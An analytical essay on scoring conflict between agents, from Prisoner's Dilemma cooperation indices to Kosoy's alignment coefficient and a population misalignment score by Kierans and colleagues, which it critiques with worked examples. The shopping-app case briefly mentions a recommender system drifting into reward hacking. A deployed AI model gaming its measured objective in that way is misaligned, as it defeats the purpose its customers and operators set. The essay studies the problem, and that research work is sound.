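Experimenters often summarize a Prisoner's Dilemma with the cooperation index K = (R − P)/(T − S), where T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs. Grinberg and Hristova credit it to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1965 work and report that the probability of cooperating rises with it. The index is 0.4 for the original caps game and (b − 1)/(b + 1) for the giving game, or 0.33 when b is 2 and 0.82 when b is 10. Across giving games, it carries the same information as the payoff correlation, which equals −(1 − K²)/(1 + K²).

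Payoff correlation fits behaviour well in some experiments. In *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, Zizzo (2004) calls it "game harmony" and reports that it explains about 80% of the variance in behaviour in Rapoport and Chammah's data. Their subjects played repeatedly, however, so some may have cooperated in one round to earn cooperation in the next.

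*Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* found that harmony measures explained two thirds or more of the variance in average cooperation across games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game and three trust games. This mixture makes the measures look more predictive, because cooperating in a coordination game is in each player's own interest, so even selfish players would do it more often there than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The measures also explained less of the variance in harder tests. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, Zizzo and Tan explained about half the variance once they separated their data by experiment, country and learning history. With randomly generated games, Zizzo reports correlations between harmony and cooperation of a little over 0.55, which corresponds to about 30% of the variance.

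The Prisoner's Dilemma alone provides a stricter test. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined data from 96 studies, covering more than 3,500 participants, and used two indices rather than one. Risk is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/P. Temptation is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the payoff for doing so, (T − R)/T. Risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained differences between games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded that reducing the risk of cooperating is a more promising policy than reducing temptation.

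Percentage indices like these depend on where the payoff scale starts. In the giving game P is 0, so risk is undefined. If the experimenter first hands each player 1, risk becomes 100%, and if the experimenter hands each player 10 instead, risk is 10%, although the choice between giving and keeping is the same. The cooperation index doesn't have this problem because it uses only differences between payoffs.

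The finding about risk has not held up well. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with changing partners. Across all 73, an increase of 0.1 in risk went with a fall of 2.6 percentage points in cooperation. But some of these games weren't strict Prisoner's Dilemmas, and in others the players' combined payoff was at least as high when only one cooperated as when both did. Gächter and colleagues excluded both kinds, and in the remaining 36 games the fall was only 0.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The smaller sample may have been too small to detect a real effect, and risk may matter more in the excluded games.

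Gächter and colleagues then designed eight games covering every combination of high and low risk, temptation and efficiency. Efficiency here means the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection as a share of the reward, (R − P)/R. In the first study, 162 students and 160 online workers played all eight games without learning anyone else's choices until the end. In the second, 1,609 online workers played one game each.

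The reward was 500 in every game. The table gives the other payoffs, the two scores and the share of people who cooperated. The payoff correlations again use equal weights.

| T | P | S | Cooperation index | Payoff correlation | Students | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.59 | −0.49 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.52 | −0.57 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
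| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.42 | −0.65 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | −0.72 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.24 | −0.82 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.18 | −0.75 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.16 | −0.93 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.13 | −0.96 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Players generally cooperated more in games with less conflict. A game's payoff correlation correlated with its cooperation rate at 0.92 for the students, 0.75 for the online workers who played all eight games and 0.65 for those who played one, though each figure is based on only eight games. Gächter and colleagues found that the cooperation index explained 26% of the variance across all 24 cooperation rates. An increase of 0.1 in the index was associated with a rise of about 3 percentage points in the cooperation rate.

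When Gächter and colleagues separated the effects of risk, temptation and efficiency, risk had no clear effect in any of their experiments. Higher temptation reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but not among those who played one. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice a change in temptation when they can compare several games. If so, a conflict score predicts choices in such experiments partly because the same people see several games. Efficiency affected cooperation in both groups. Among people who played one game, an increase of 0.1 in efficiency raised cooperation by 1.8 points. Contrary to Mengel's advice, Gächter and colleagues recommend raising the benefits of mutual cooperation instead of reducing its risks.

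### Why the scores work at all

In all these games, people who cared only about their own money would defect whatever the payoffs, so something else must explain the pattern. People may put some value on what the other player receives, which Zizzo models by adding a fraction of the other's payoff to each player's own. In the giving game, giving costs 1 and brings the other player b, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values the other's money at more than 1/b of their own. This threshold falls from a half when b is 2 to a tenth when b is 10, so more people will meet it and give.

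Zizzo proves that if the fraction is large enough, the outcome with the highest total is always a Nash equilibrium. Adding the fraction also raises the correlation between the players' payoffs. A person who gives for this reason is therefore playing a game with less conflict than the one in the money table, and may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The score for the money table predicts behaviour partly because people have concerns the table leaves out.

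Players' expectations of each other also affect whether they cooperate. In the one-game study, people who thought their partner was 10 points more likely to cooperate were 5.7 points more likely to cooperate themselves, after controlling for the payoffs. Two pairs of players with the same payoff table can therefore behave quite differently if their expectations differ.

A conflict score can predict cooperation correctly and still mislead about losses. Suppose 45% of people give when b is 2 and 60% give when b is 10. (Gächter and colleagues' estimate would imply this 15-point rise, though a b of 10 is well outside the range they tested.) The average player gets 0.45 in the first game, compared with 1 if everyone gave, and 5.4 in the second, compared with 9. The average loss grows from 0.55 to 3.6, even though measured conflict falls and cooperation rises.

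### Scoring the choice instead of the table

If behaviour depends on concerns and expectations that a payoff table omits, one could score the behaviour directly. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked online how to place any two-player game on a scale from constant-sum to common-payoff, and what information would have to be added to the payoff table. He suspected that the answer would depend on the players' strategies, and that player A could be more aligned with player B than B is with A.

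Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered with a coefficient. Hold A's strategy fixed, and find the lowest and highest expected utility that B could give A by any choice of strategy. B's alignment with A is then

(A's actual expected utility − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The coefficient is 0 if B does the worst it could for A and 1 if B does the best. Rescaling A's utilities doesn't change it, and B's utilities don't appear in the formula. To include them, Kosoy suggested assuming that B plays a best response or that both players are in a Nash equilibrium.

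In the giving game, Rose can raise Bill's payoff by b or leave it unchanged. Her best response is always to keep her money, which is the worst she can do for him, so her coefficient is 0 for every value of b. If she gives, the coefficient is 1, and if she gives with probability 0.6, it is 0.6. In this game the coefficient is the probability that she gives, so it describes her behavior but doesn't help predict it.

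Kosoy pointed out that equilibrium play can also leave the coefficient undefined. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In equilibrium both choose at random, so nothing B does can change A's expected utility, and the formula divides zero by zero. To fix this, Kosoy let B choose after seeing A's strategy.

Turner accepted the coefficient as a solution, but one commenter objected that it measures an outcome, whereas alignment is a property of agents or incentives. An AI system is not aligned with us just because it happens to help us once; we want it to act well across a wide range of situations. The formula could cover all of them if we treated everything the system ever does as the "game" and its whole program as its "strategy". But requiring a high coefficient would then add nothing to requiring that the system's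 behaviour have high expected utility for us.

The same commenter suggested making the coefficient describe incentives by measuring how much B's best response to each of A's strategies benefits A. This version gives 0 in constant-sum games and 1 in common-payoff games, except where B's choice makes no difference to A. But it also gives 0 in the giving game, so it cannot distinguish a Prisoner's Dilemma with a large shared gain from a game with none.

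Another commenter argued that the question was ill-posed. If the numbers in the table are utilities, they already include everything the players care about, so constant-sum players are unaligned and common-payoff players are aligned by definition. Alignment would be a separate quantity only if the table listed resources such as money. It would then measure how far the players' concern for each other turned the game into a common-payoff game. Turner replied that players need not choose best responses. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but either can catch a hare alone. If you hunt stag and your partner chases hares, both of you do worse than if your partner had joined you, and Turner considered such a partner less aligned with you than one who joins in.

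The second objection is persuasive where the numbers are utilities, since a player who passes up an outcome they prefer has probably made a mistake. It is weaker in the laboratory, where the numbers are money and the players' concern for each other is unknown. But a single choice shows little about that concern, and Kosoy's coefficient doesn't depend on what the choice cost the player. Rose scores 1 for giving Bill 10 when it costs her 1, and would score the same if it made her richer.

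Another participant in the discussion proposed measuring how much utility a player would give up for each unit the other player gains. Observing Rose's choices at several values of b would measure this. If she keeps her money when b is 2 but gives when b is 10, she values Bill's money at between a tenth and a half of her own, provided that her choice doesn't depend on what she expects him to do. Evidence from Gächter and colleagues suggests that many people's choices do depend on such expectations.

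## How is goal conflict measured in a large, mixed population?

Payoff tables become unmanageable as groups grow. Ten agents with two options each can produce 1,024 outcomes, and a full table would need ten utilities for each. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a population model based on what each agent wants, how incompatible those goals are and how much each agent cares. The model treats people and AI systems alike. It calculates a misalignment score, which is the average conflict over all pairs of agents, weighted by how much they care.

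### From disagreement to goal conflict

The model began as a way of measuring controversy. In *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan (2017) argued that whether a topic such as climate change is controversial depends on the population. They defined "contention" as the chance that two people drawn at random from a population hold conflicting stances on a topic. People with no stance conflict with nobody. They divided this chance by its highest possible value, so that an even split always scores 1.

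Contention alone could not distinguish Brexit from "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Both divided the people interested in them. Jang and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, importance, the share of the population that a topic affects.

They checked the measure on opinion polls, tweets and Wikipedia. In polls by the Pew Research Center, evolution was highly contentious among American adults but not among American scientists. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% of voters chose to remain in the European Union, contention over Brexit was only 0.16. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017), a preprint of the same work, shows how much the score depends on people without a stance. Contention over the 2016 US presidential election was 0.89 among voters, but 0.31 among everyone eligible to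 vote, an estimated 41.1% of whom did not vote. Two people can conflict only if both voted, so including non-voters multiplies the score by the square of the turnout, or about 0.35.

Most of these results follow directly from the percentages used to calculate them, so they show that the measure behaves sensibly but could hardly have shown that it was wrong. Wikipedia was a harder test because other people had already labelled some of its articles as controversial. Given one controversial and one uncontroversial article, contention among the editors was higher for the controversial one 64.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An existing measure was equally accurate. Multiplying by importance raised the figure for contention to 66.0% but lowered the figure for the existing measure to 63.0%, so this is weak evidence for including importance.

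Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2022) presented the first version of the population model in a talk. They replaced topics with problem areas, stances with goals, and people with agents of any kind. By 2025 the model also gave each agent a separate weight in each problem area and averaged over several areas. It no longer allowed the same agent to be drawn twice and no longer divided by the highest possible value.

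People can have conflicting stances without having conflicting goals. Two people who disagree about the colour of a dress, for example, don't prevent each other from getting anything they want. The polls and tweets therefore provide little evidence about whether the new model, which replaces stances with goals, measures goal conflict, even though much of the arithmetic is the same.

### Ten agents and a plot of land

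Suppose a housing cooperative has a spare plot of land. Five residents want a vegetable garden and three want a playground. Two AI agents manage the cooperative's finances, and both have the goal of renting the plot out for parking.

The use of the plot is one problem area, meaning one issue on which each agent holds at most one goal. Each pair of goals gets a conflict value from 0, for fully compatible goals, to 1, for mutually exclusive ones. A goal never conflicts with itself or with the absence of a goal. Each agent also has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about the area. If c is the conflict value of two agents' goals and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, the pair contributes

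c × √(w₁ × w₂)

and the score for the area is the average contribution over all pairs of different agents. (Kierans and colleagues write the formula for a single random pair and explain in words that it covers every pair.)

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If the plot has room for only one use and everyone cares fully, each pair with different goals contributes 1. There are 5 × 3 = 15 gardener-playground supporter pairs, 5 × 2 = 10 gardener-AI agent pairs, and 3 × 2 = 6 playground supporter-AI agent pairs. The score is 31/45, or 0.69. The published formula counts each pair in both orders, which gives the same score, 62/90.

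Now suppose a small playground could fit beside a smaller garden, so the conflict value of those two goals falls from 1 to 0.4. The score drops to 0.49. Suppose also that one playground supporter's children have nearly grown up, so her weight falls from 1 to 0.25. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so every pair that includes her now contributes half as much, and the score drops to 0.44.

| Pairs | Number | Total conflict, exclusive goals | Garden and playground partly compatible | One resident also cares less |
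|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden and playground | 15 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| Garden and parking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Playground and parking | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Same goal | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All pairs** | **45** | **31** | **22** | **20** |
| **Misalignment score** | | **0.69** | **0.49** | **0.44** |

The first of these scores is an old one. When goals are mutually exclusive, everyone has one and all weights are 1, the misalignment score is simply the chance that two randomly drawn agents belong to different groups:

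1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + … ] / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of agents and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the groups. Social scientists call this measure fractionalisation when they apply it to the ethnic or religious diversity of countries, and ecologists call it Simpson's index when they apply it to the diversity of species. In a workshop version of the model, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2023) instead said that the formula is identical to entropy when every agent has a goal. Both are highest when all groups are equally large, but entropy keeps rising without limit as the number of groups grows, while fractionalisation never exceeds 1.

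The square root in the formula is the geometric mean of the two weights. Kierans and colleagues chose it partly because it is low when one agent cares a lot and the other hardly at all. With weights of 1 and 0, the geometric mean is 0, while the ordinary average is 0.5. This suits quarrels, in which both sides usually care about the outcome, but it works less well for harm caused by indifference. If the AI agents had been told to rent out the plot but gave the matter a weight of 0, their conflict with the gardeners would add nothing to the score, even though they might still rent it out.

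Kierans and colleagues then take the simple average of the scores across problem areas. An agent's weights need not add up to 1, so it can care a great deal about everything. Because areas are scored separately, the measure can describe a couple who fight over money but agree on how to raise their children. Suppose all eight residents of the cooperative want quiet after ten at night and the AI agents have no goal on the matter. That area scores 0, and averaging it with the first area's 0.44 gives an overall score of 0.22.

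The cooperative could lower its score further by adding more areas, however trivial, on which everyone agrees. To limit this problem, the 2023 version proposed dividing the weighted conflict by the total weight, so that goals nobody cared about would hardly count. The 2025 formula divides by the number of areas instead, so an area with no conflict counts in full whatever its weights. The choice of areas therefore matters, and Kierans and colleagues admit that dividing a situation into problem areas is easy by intuition but hard to define rigorously.

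### The highest possible score

With mutually exclusive goals and full weights, the score is highest when the groups are as equal as possible. Suppose one goal has *a* supporters and another has *b*, where *a* is larger than *b* by at least two. If an agent switches from the larger group to the smaller one, it stops agreeing with *a* − 1 agents and starts agreeing with only *b*. More pairs now conflict, so the score goes up. Each such switch raises the score until no two groups differ in size by more than one.

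When n agents divide equally among k goals, each agent shares its goal with n/k − 1 others and conflicts with the remaining n − n/k. Dividing by the n − 1 agents it could be paired with gives the maximum:

(n − n/k) / (n − 1) = (k − 1)/k × n/(n − 1)

In the 2025 paper, Kierans and colleagues say that scores for equal groups range from 0 up to, but not including, (k − 1)/k. In their appendix, they derive the correct maximum but then mistakenly call (k − 1)/k its "exclusive upper bound". The score for equal groups is (k − 1)/k multiplied by n/(n − 1). Since n/(n − 1) is always greater than 1, the score is always above (k − 1)/k and falls toward it as the population grows.

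| Number of agents | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 120 | 0.504 | 0.672 | 0.756 |
| Limit for very large populations, (k − 1)/k | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

Two agents with opposed goals score 1, twice the supposed bound of 0.5. The cooperative starts at 0.69, above the supposed bound of 0.67 for three goals, even though its groups are uneven.

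The mistake probably comes from the change in sampling. Jang and colleagues allowed the same person to be drawn twice, which lowers the score because nobody conflicts with themselves. The denominator is then n² instead of n(n − 1), and (k − 1)/k is the correct maximum. The 2023 version of the population model still allowed repeated draws. Later versions excluded them but kept the old bound.

None of this matters for a poll of thousands of people because, as Dori-Hacohen and colleagues had already noted, the two kinds of sampling give very similar results except in extremely small populations. But the population model is also meant for small groups, such as a customer, a retailer and a recommendation system. The score of such a small group is not directly comparable with that of a group of a different size. For example, a fully opposed pair scores 1 and two opposed camps of 60 score 0.504,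 though both populations are evenly split.

The score also depends on the number of goals. Jang and colleagues removed this effect by dividing by (k − 1)/k. Kierans and colleagues kept it, and suggested in 2023 that a maximum below 1 might be desirable. On their scale, a large population split equally among five exclusive goals (0.8) is more misaligned than one split equally between two (0.5). This ranking is right if misalignment means the chance of meeting someone with a different goal, but many people would expect worse conflict between two large camps.

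### What is the score a probability of?

Kierans and colleagues define the conflict value as the probability that two goals are incompatible, but they also say that it allows for different degrees of conflict. The probability of a conflict is different from its degree. The 0.4 for the garden and the playground could mean that the two can certainly share the plot but get in each other's way to some extent. Or it could mean that nobody has measured the plot yet, and there is a 40% chance that it is too small for both.

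On the first reading, the misalignment score before the resident lost interest is 0.49. On the second, the score is 0.69 if the plot is too small and 0.36 if it is big enough, and 0.49 is only the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. If the uses partly interfere, the residents need to work out a compromise, but if the problem is uncertainty about the plot's size, someone should measure it.

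Weights make the score harder to interpret. The unweighted score, 0.69, is the probability that two randomly drawn agents hold incompatible goals. Kierans and colleagues also write the weighted score, 0.44, as a probability, but they don't describe an event that it is the probability of. The weights can't be read as independent chances that each agent cares enough to object, because the chance that both object would then be the product of their weights, and the score uses the square root of that product. For weights of 1 and 0.25, the product is 0.25 and the square root is 0.5.

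The weighted score is better read as an average of conflict multiplied by concern. Two agents who disagree completely about something moderately important to both (conflict 1, weights 0.5) score 0.5, the same as two agents who disagree partly about something they care about fully (conflict 0.5, weights 1). Telling these cases apart requires the conflict values and weights as well as the score. The weights also have to be on a common scale, since the formula treats a resident's 0.5 and an AI system's 0.5 as the same amount of concern.

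Kierans and colleagues state three assumptions behind their formula. The first is that each agent holds no more than one goal in each problem area. A resident who would like both a garden and a playground therefore needs a separate goal of "both", with its own conflict values. (Jang and colleagues' general model let people hold several stances at once, even conflicting ones, but they found that version very hard to estimate.)

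The second assumption is that an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. If ten residents with no view about the plot join the cooperative in the original version of the example, there are still 31 conflicting pairs, but now out of 190. The score falls from 0.69 to 0.16, even though the original ten agents are no closer to agreement. Whoever calculates the score has to decide whether to include agents without a goal in the population.

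The third assumption is that every agent is equally likely to be drawn, so the chair of the cooperative counts as much as a resident who never attends a meeting. For AI systems, one must also decide what counts as one agent. If the two financial agents are copies of one program with the same instructions, one could argue for counting them once. The groups would then have 5, 3 and 1 members, and the score would be 23/36, or about 0.64.

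### What can the agents do to each other?

The misalignment score for the plot measures what agents want but not what they can do about it, so it is the same whether the AI agents can sign a lease themselves or can only make suggestions. Rossi (2009), in *Measuring Conflict and Power in Strategic Settings*, proposed an index for any number of players that includes both, but it again requires a full payoff table.

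Rossi first divides each player's payoffs by that player's best payoff, so that each player's best outcome is worth 1. He then calculates the worth of every possible coalition, including single players and the whole group. A coalition chooses a joint action, and everyone outside it responds together in the way that is best for them. If several responses are equally good for the outsiders, they pick the one that is worst for the coalition. The coalition's worth is the highest average payoff its members can get under these conditions. The whole group has no outsiders, so its worth is the best average payoff in the table. Rossi's index is 1 minus the average worth of all the coalitions. If some outcome is best for everybody, he sets every coalition's worth to 1, so the index is 0.

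Bill and Rose can form only three coalitions. In the original game, Bill's best payoff is 5. Acting alone, he should expect Rose to keep her cap whatever he does, so the most he can get is 1, or 0.2 after rescaling. The same is true for Rose. Together they can swap caps and get 3 each, or 0.6 after rescaling.

| | Original game | Shared concern (common-payoff) | Identical caps (constant-sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
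| Worth of Bill alone | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worth of Rose alone | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worth of both together | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Rossi's index** | **0.67** | **0** | **0.5** |

The index puts more conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the constant-sum game, where the players' preferences are exactly opposed. When the caps are identical, each player can secure half of their best payoff by keeping their own cap, and the other can't prevent it. In the original game, each can limit the other to a fifth of their best payoff. Rossi acknowledges that the index measures power and the scope for retaliation as well as conflict. The index is therefore a poor guide to how far two players' goals diverge, but it may be more informative about how badly things could go if they fell out.

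The index reaches its maximum in what Rossi calls a full conflict game, where no outcome gives more than one player a positive payoff and any coalition smaller than the whole group can be left with nothing. Suppose two heirs can each claim an estate. A sole claimant gets all of it, for a payoff of 1. If both claim, legal fees consume the estate, and if neither does, it goes to the state. Either heir can hold the other to 0 by claiming. Together they can arrange for one of them to inherit, which gives them an average payoff of 1/2. The three possible coalitions are therefore worth 0, 0 and 1/2, an average of 1/6, so the index is 5/6.

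With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, and only the whole group can achieve anything, namely an average of 1/n. The maximum is therefore

1 − 1/[n(2ⁿ − 1)]

which is 5/6 for two players and 20/21 for three. Rossi wanted it to rise with the number of players, on the intuition that there is more conflict when more people have mutually exclusive goals. The population model does not share this feature. If every agent has its own exclusive goal and cares fully about it, the misalignment score is 1 for two agents and 1 for two hundred.

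Rossi's index stays the same if a player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant, but it changes if a constant is added to them. If every payoff in the original caps game goes up by 1, the index falls from 0.67 to 0.56. Always setting each player's worst payoff to 0 prevents this, and Rossi recommends doing so when some payoffs are negative. The larger obstacle is that the index requires far more information than the population model, which describes the cooperative's dispute with ten goals, ten weights and three conflict values. Rossi's index would need the worth of 1,023 coalitions, and even if each agent had only two actions, calculating them would take a table of 10,240 payoffs.

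## What have simulations and case studies of the population model shown?

Because the population model needs so little information, a laptop can score thousands of invented groups. Kierans and colleagues presented early versions in 2022 and 2023 without simulations, leaving "more thorough verification" for later. Their 2025 paper adds five simulations and two case studies, about a shopping app and a self-driving car. Most of the simulation results follow algebraically from the formula, and the case studies depend on conflict values that the researchers chose.

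### Five simulations

Each simulation creates a set of agents, gives every agent one goal in each problem area and calculates the misalignment score. The agents never act, negotiate or change their goals. Except where the table shows otherwise, the simulations assume that different goals are mutually exclusive and that every agent cares fully about its goals.

| What varied | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
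| Number of areas | 1 to 5 areas with 3 goals each; up to 100 agents with random goals | Scores vary widely in small groups, then settle at the same value however many areas there are |
| Number of goals | 4 areas with 2 to 5 goals each; up to 100 agents with random goals | Scores rise with the number of goals, approaching 0.5 for two goals and 0.8 for five |
| Weights | 1 to 4 areas with 2 or 4 goals each; one goal's supporters in one area care less and less | The score falls, but by less when there are more areas |
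| Distribution of goals | 1 area with 2 to 5 goals; 1,000 agents, of whom a varying share hold the first goal and the rest divide evenly | The score is highest when all groups are equal |
| Conflict levels | 1 to 3 areas with 1 to 10 goals each; 120 agents with random weights from 0.25 to 0.75; conflict values from 0.25 to 1 | The score rises with the number of goals and with the average conflict value |

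When agents pick one of k goals at random, the chance that two of them pick different goals is (k − 1)/k, or 2/3 with three goals. The score averages over pairs and areas, so its expected value is also 2/3 for any number of agents and areas. Only the spread between runs changes. In a single area with three goals, the standard deviation is 0.47 for two agents, 0.07 for ten and 0.007 for a hundred.

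Kierans and colleagues infer from the shrinking spread that misalignment becomes more predictable as real systems grow. This holds if agents choose their goals independently, as they do in the simulation, but it can fail if agents follow leaders. Suppose 100 agents form two factions of 50, each adopting its leader's goal, and each leader picks one of three goals at random. The score is then 0 a third of the time and 0.51 otherwise, which makes it about as hard to predict as the score of three or four independent agents.

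The paper also cites the simulations as confirming the mistaken bound in its appendix, that scores for equal groups stay below (k − 1)/k. They can't confirm this, because (k − 1)/k is the average score for random goals, so some runs must score above it. With ten agents and two goals in one area, about two thirds of random assignments exceed the bound of 0.5.

The simulation of goal distributions involves no chance at all, so its results are simply a graph of the formula. If a share x of a large population holds the first goal, the score is

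1 − x² − (1 − x)²/(k − 1)

which is highest when x is 1/k. In an article for general readers, which Stuff (2025) republished from The Conversation, Kierans says that the team "found" this peak in simulations. It could not have come out any other way.

Kierans and colleagues misdescribe the weight simulation when they write that reducing one goal group's weight to zero effectively eliminates misalignment in that area. This is true only with two goals, when every conflicting pair includes someone from each group. With four equal groups, only half of the conflicting pairs include the zero-weight group. The other three groups still conflict with one another, so the score falls from 0.75 to about 0.375. With k equal groups, 2/k of the conflict disappears. If the gardeners in the housing cooperative lost all interest in the plot, the playground supporters and the AI agents would still disagree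 about it, and the score would fall from 0.69 to 0.13.

Because the formula uses the square root of the weights, most of the fall comes when the weight is already low. For two equal groups, halving one group's weight lowers the score only from 0.5 to 0.35. (The text of the paper gives 1,000 agents for this simulation and the caption gives 100, but the expected score is the same for both.)

The expected score in the simulation of conflict levels is the product of three numbers: the average conflict value, (k − 1)/k, and a factor for the weights. Here k is the number of goals, and the factor for the weights is about 0.49 if they are spread evenly over their range. With ten goals and full conflict, the expected score is then 0.44. Only the average of the conflict values affects the expected score, so one area with a value of 0.5 gives the same expected score as three areas with values of 0.25,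 0.5 and 0.75.

Kierans and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model captures the combined effect of conflicts in different areas. But they had already chosen to average across areas. If they had squared the conflict values first, giving severe conflicts more weight, the three areas would have scored higher than the single one. Rerunning the simulation would not have helped them choose between the two versions.

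Simulations of this kind are still useful for catching mistakes. If the program had counted every conflicting pair twice, two goals would have produced a score near 1 instead of 0.5. The simulations also led Kierans and colleagues to drop a requirement that each agent's weights add up to a fixed total, because it made the scores depend more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities. With five areas and a total of 1, for example, the average weight is only 0.2.

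### A shopping app

The first case study has three agents: a customer, a large retailer and the recommender system in the retailer's app. When the customer orders groceries, the app's suggestions save time. Late one night, the app leads the customer to buy holiday decorations on clearance. The customer regrets the purchase and returns the decorations for a refund.

Groceries and household goods are separate problem areas. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price and the retailer wants more profit. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying and the retailer wants to clear its stock. The recommender's goal in both areas is to maximise the value of the basket at checkout. The table shows each pair's conflict value multiplied by the geometric mean of the pair's weights.

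| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1) = 0.09 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1) = 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1) = 0.09 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1) = 0.25 |
| **Misalignment score** | **0.09** | **0.42** |

The overall score is the average of the two areas, 0.26.

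Kierans and colleagues say that these scores match the intuition that the three agents are much better aligned on groceries. They add that the recommender's incentives may lead to subtle reward hacking, in which a system does well on its measured objective while defeating the purpose behind it. The case illustrates their main point about AI systems, that there is no single answer to whether a recommender is "aligned". This one serves the customer well in one area and badly in the other. It also serves the retailer imperfectly, since a large order is worth little if the customer returns half of it.

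The match with intuition is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inputs already reflected that intuition. If the conflict values for household goods were all 0.1, as they are for groceries, household goods would score 0.08, slightly less than groceries, because the customer and the retailer care less about them. The entire difference between the scores for groceries (0.09) and household goods (0.42) therefore comes from the conflict values, for which Kierans and colleagues cite no data. The calculation also does not detect reward hacking, because the conflict of 0.3 between the retailer and its recommender is an assumption that nothing the recommender does could change.

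As in the cooperative, adding an area without conflict lowers the overall score. Adding the store's opening hours, which all three agents want the app to display correctly, reduces the score from 0.26 to 0.17, even though the customer still buys decorations at midnight. With four conflict-free areas, the overall score would be 0.09, as low as for groceries alone.

This dilution would matter most if decisions depended on the score. Kierans and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require new AI models to achieve certain alignment scores on a chosen set of problem areas. A developer whose model failed could then lobby to add areas that nobody disputes to the set. A regulator could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each area, which would also preserve the information that was most useful in the shopping case.

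### A pedestrian in the road

The second case study uses CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving programs. Kierans and colleagues chose a scenario in which, according to CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios*, a vehicle meets an unexpected obstacle and must either brake hard or steer around it. In their study, the obstacle is a pedestrian. Each of the eight problem areas is a kind of event that the leaderboard penalises.

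| Event to avoid | Vehicle's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at an unsuitable speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
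| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Average** | | | **0.21** |

The vehicle and the pedestrian share the goal of avoiding the event in every area. By the model's rule, a goal never conflicts with itself, so every score should be 0. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge the shared goal but assume that the agents may disagree about how to achieve it, so they set the conflict value to 0.5 in one version and 1 in another.

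With a conflict value of 1, the score for one vehicle and one pedestrian is 0.21. Kierans and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with varying proportions of vehicles and pedestrians. Even when the two groups are the same size, only about half of all pairs consist of a vehicle and a pedestrian, so the score is 0.11, or 0.05 if the conflict value is 0.5.

Kierans and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many areas with low weights. They checked this by setting all weights to 1, which raises the score for an even mix at full conflict to 0.50. Their explanation is correct, but it also means that the score is a poor measure of conflict in the emergency. When only the danger of hitting the pedestrian is counted, an even mix scores 0.35, and one vehicle and one pedestrian score 0.70. The other seven areas lower the average, even though some of them, such as red lights and stop signs, hardly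 matter to a pedestrian in front of a moving car.

The assumed disagreement is plausible for the collision itself. In the Stuff article, Kierans describes a pedestrian who wants the car to brake and a passenger who wants it to swerve. Representing this dispute without breaking the model's rule would require "brake" and "swerve" as the goals and the passenger as one of the agents. A disagreement between a car and a pedestrian is harder to imagine when both have the goal that the car obey a stop sign.

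Even the corrected version misses the important difference between a car that adopts the passenger's goal and one that adopts the pedestrian's. If the passenger, the pedestrian and the car all care fully, two of the three pairs conflict in both cases, so the score is 0.67 for each.

The vehicle's weights come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which multiply a program's driving score by 0.50 each time it hits a pedestrian and by 0.80 each time it runs a stop sign. Each weight is the share of the score lost to one such event, so the weights reflect what the benchmark's designers chose to penalize. A driving program trained differently might have quite different priorities.

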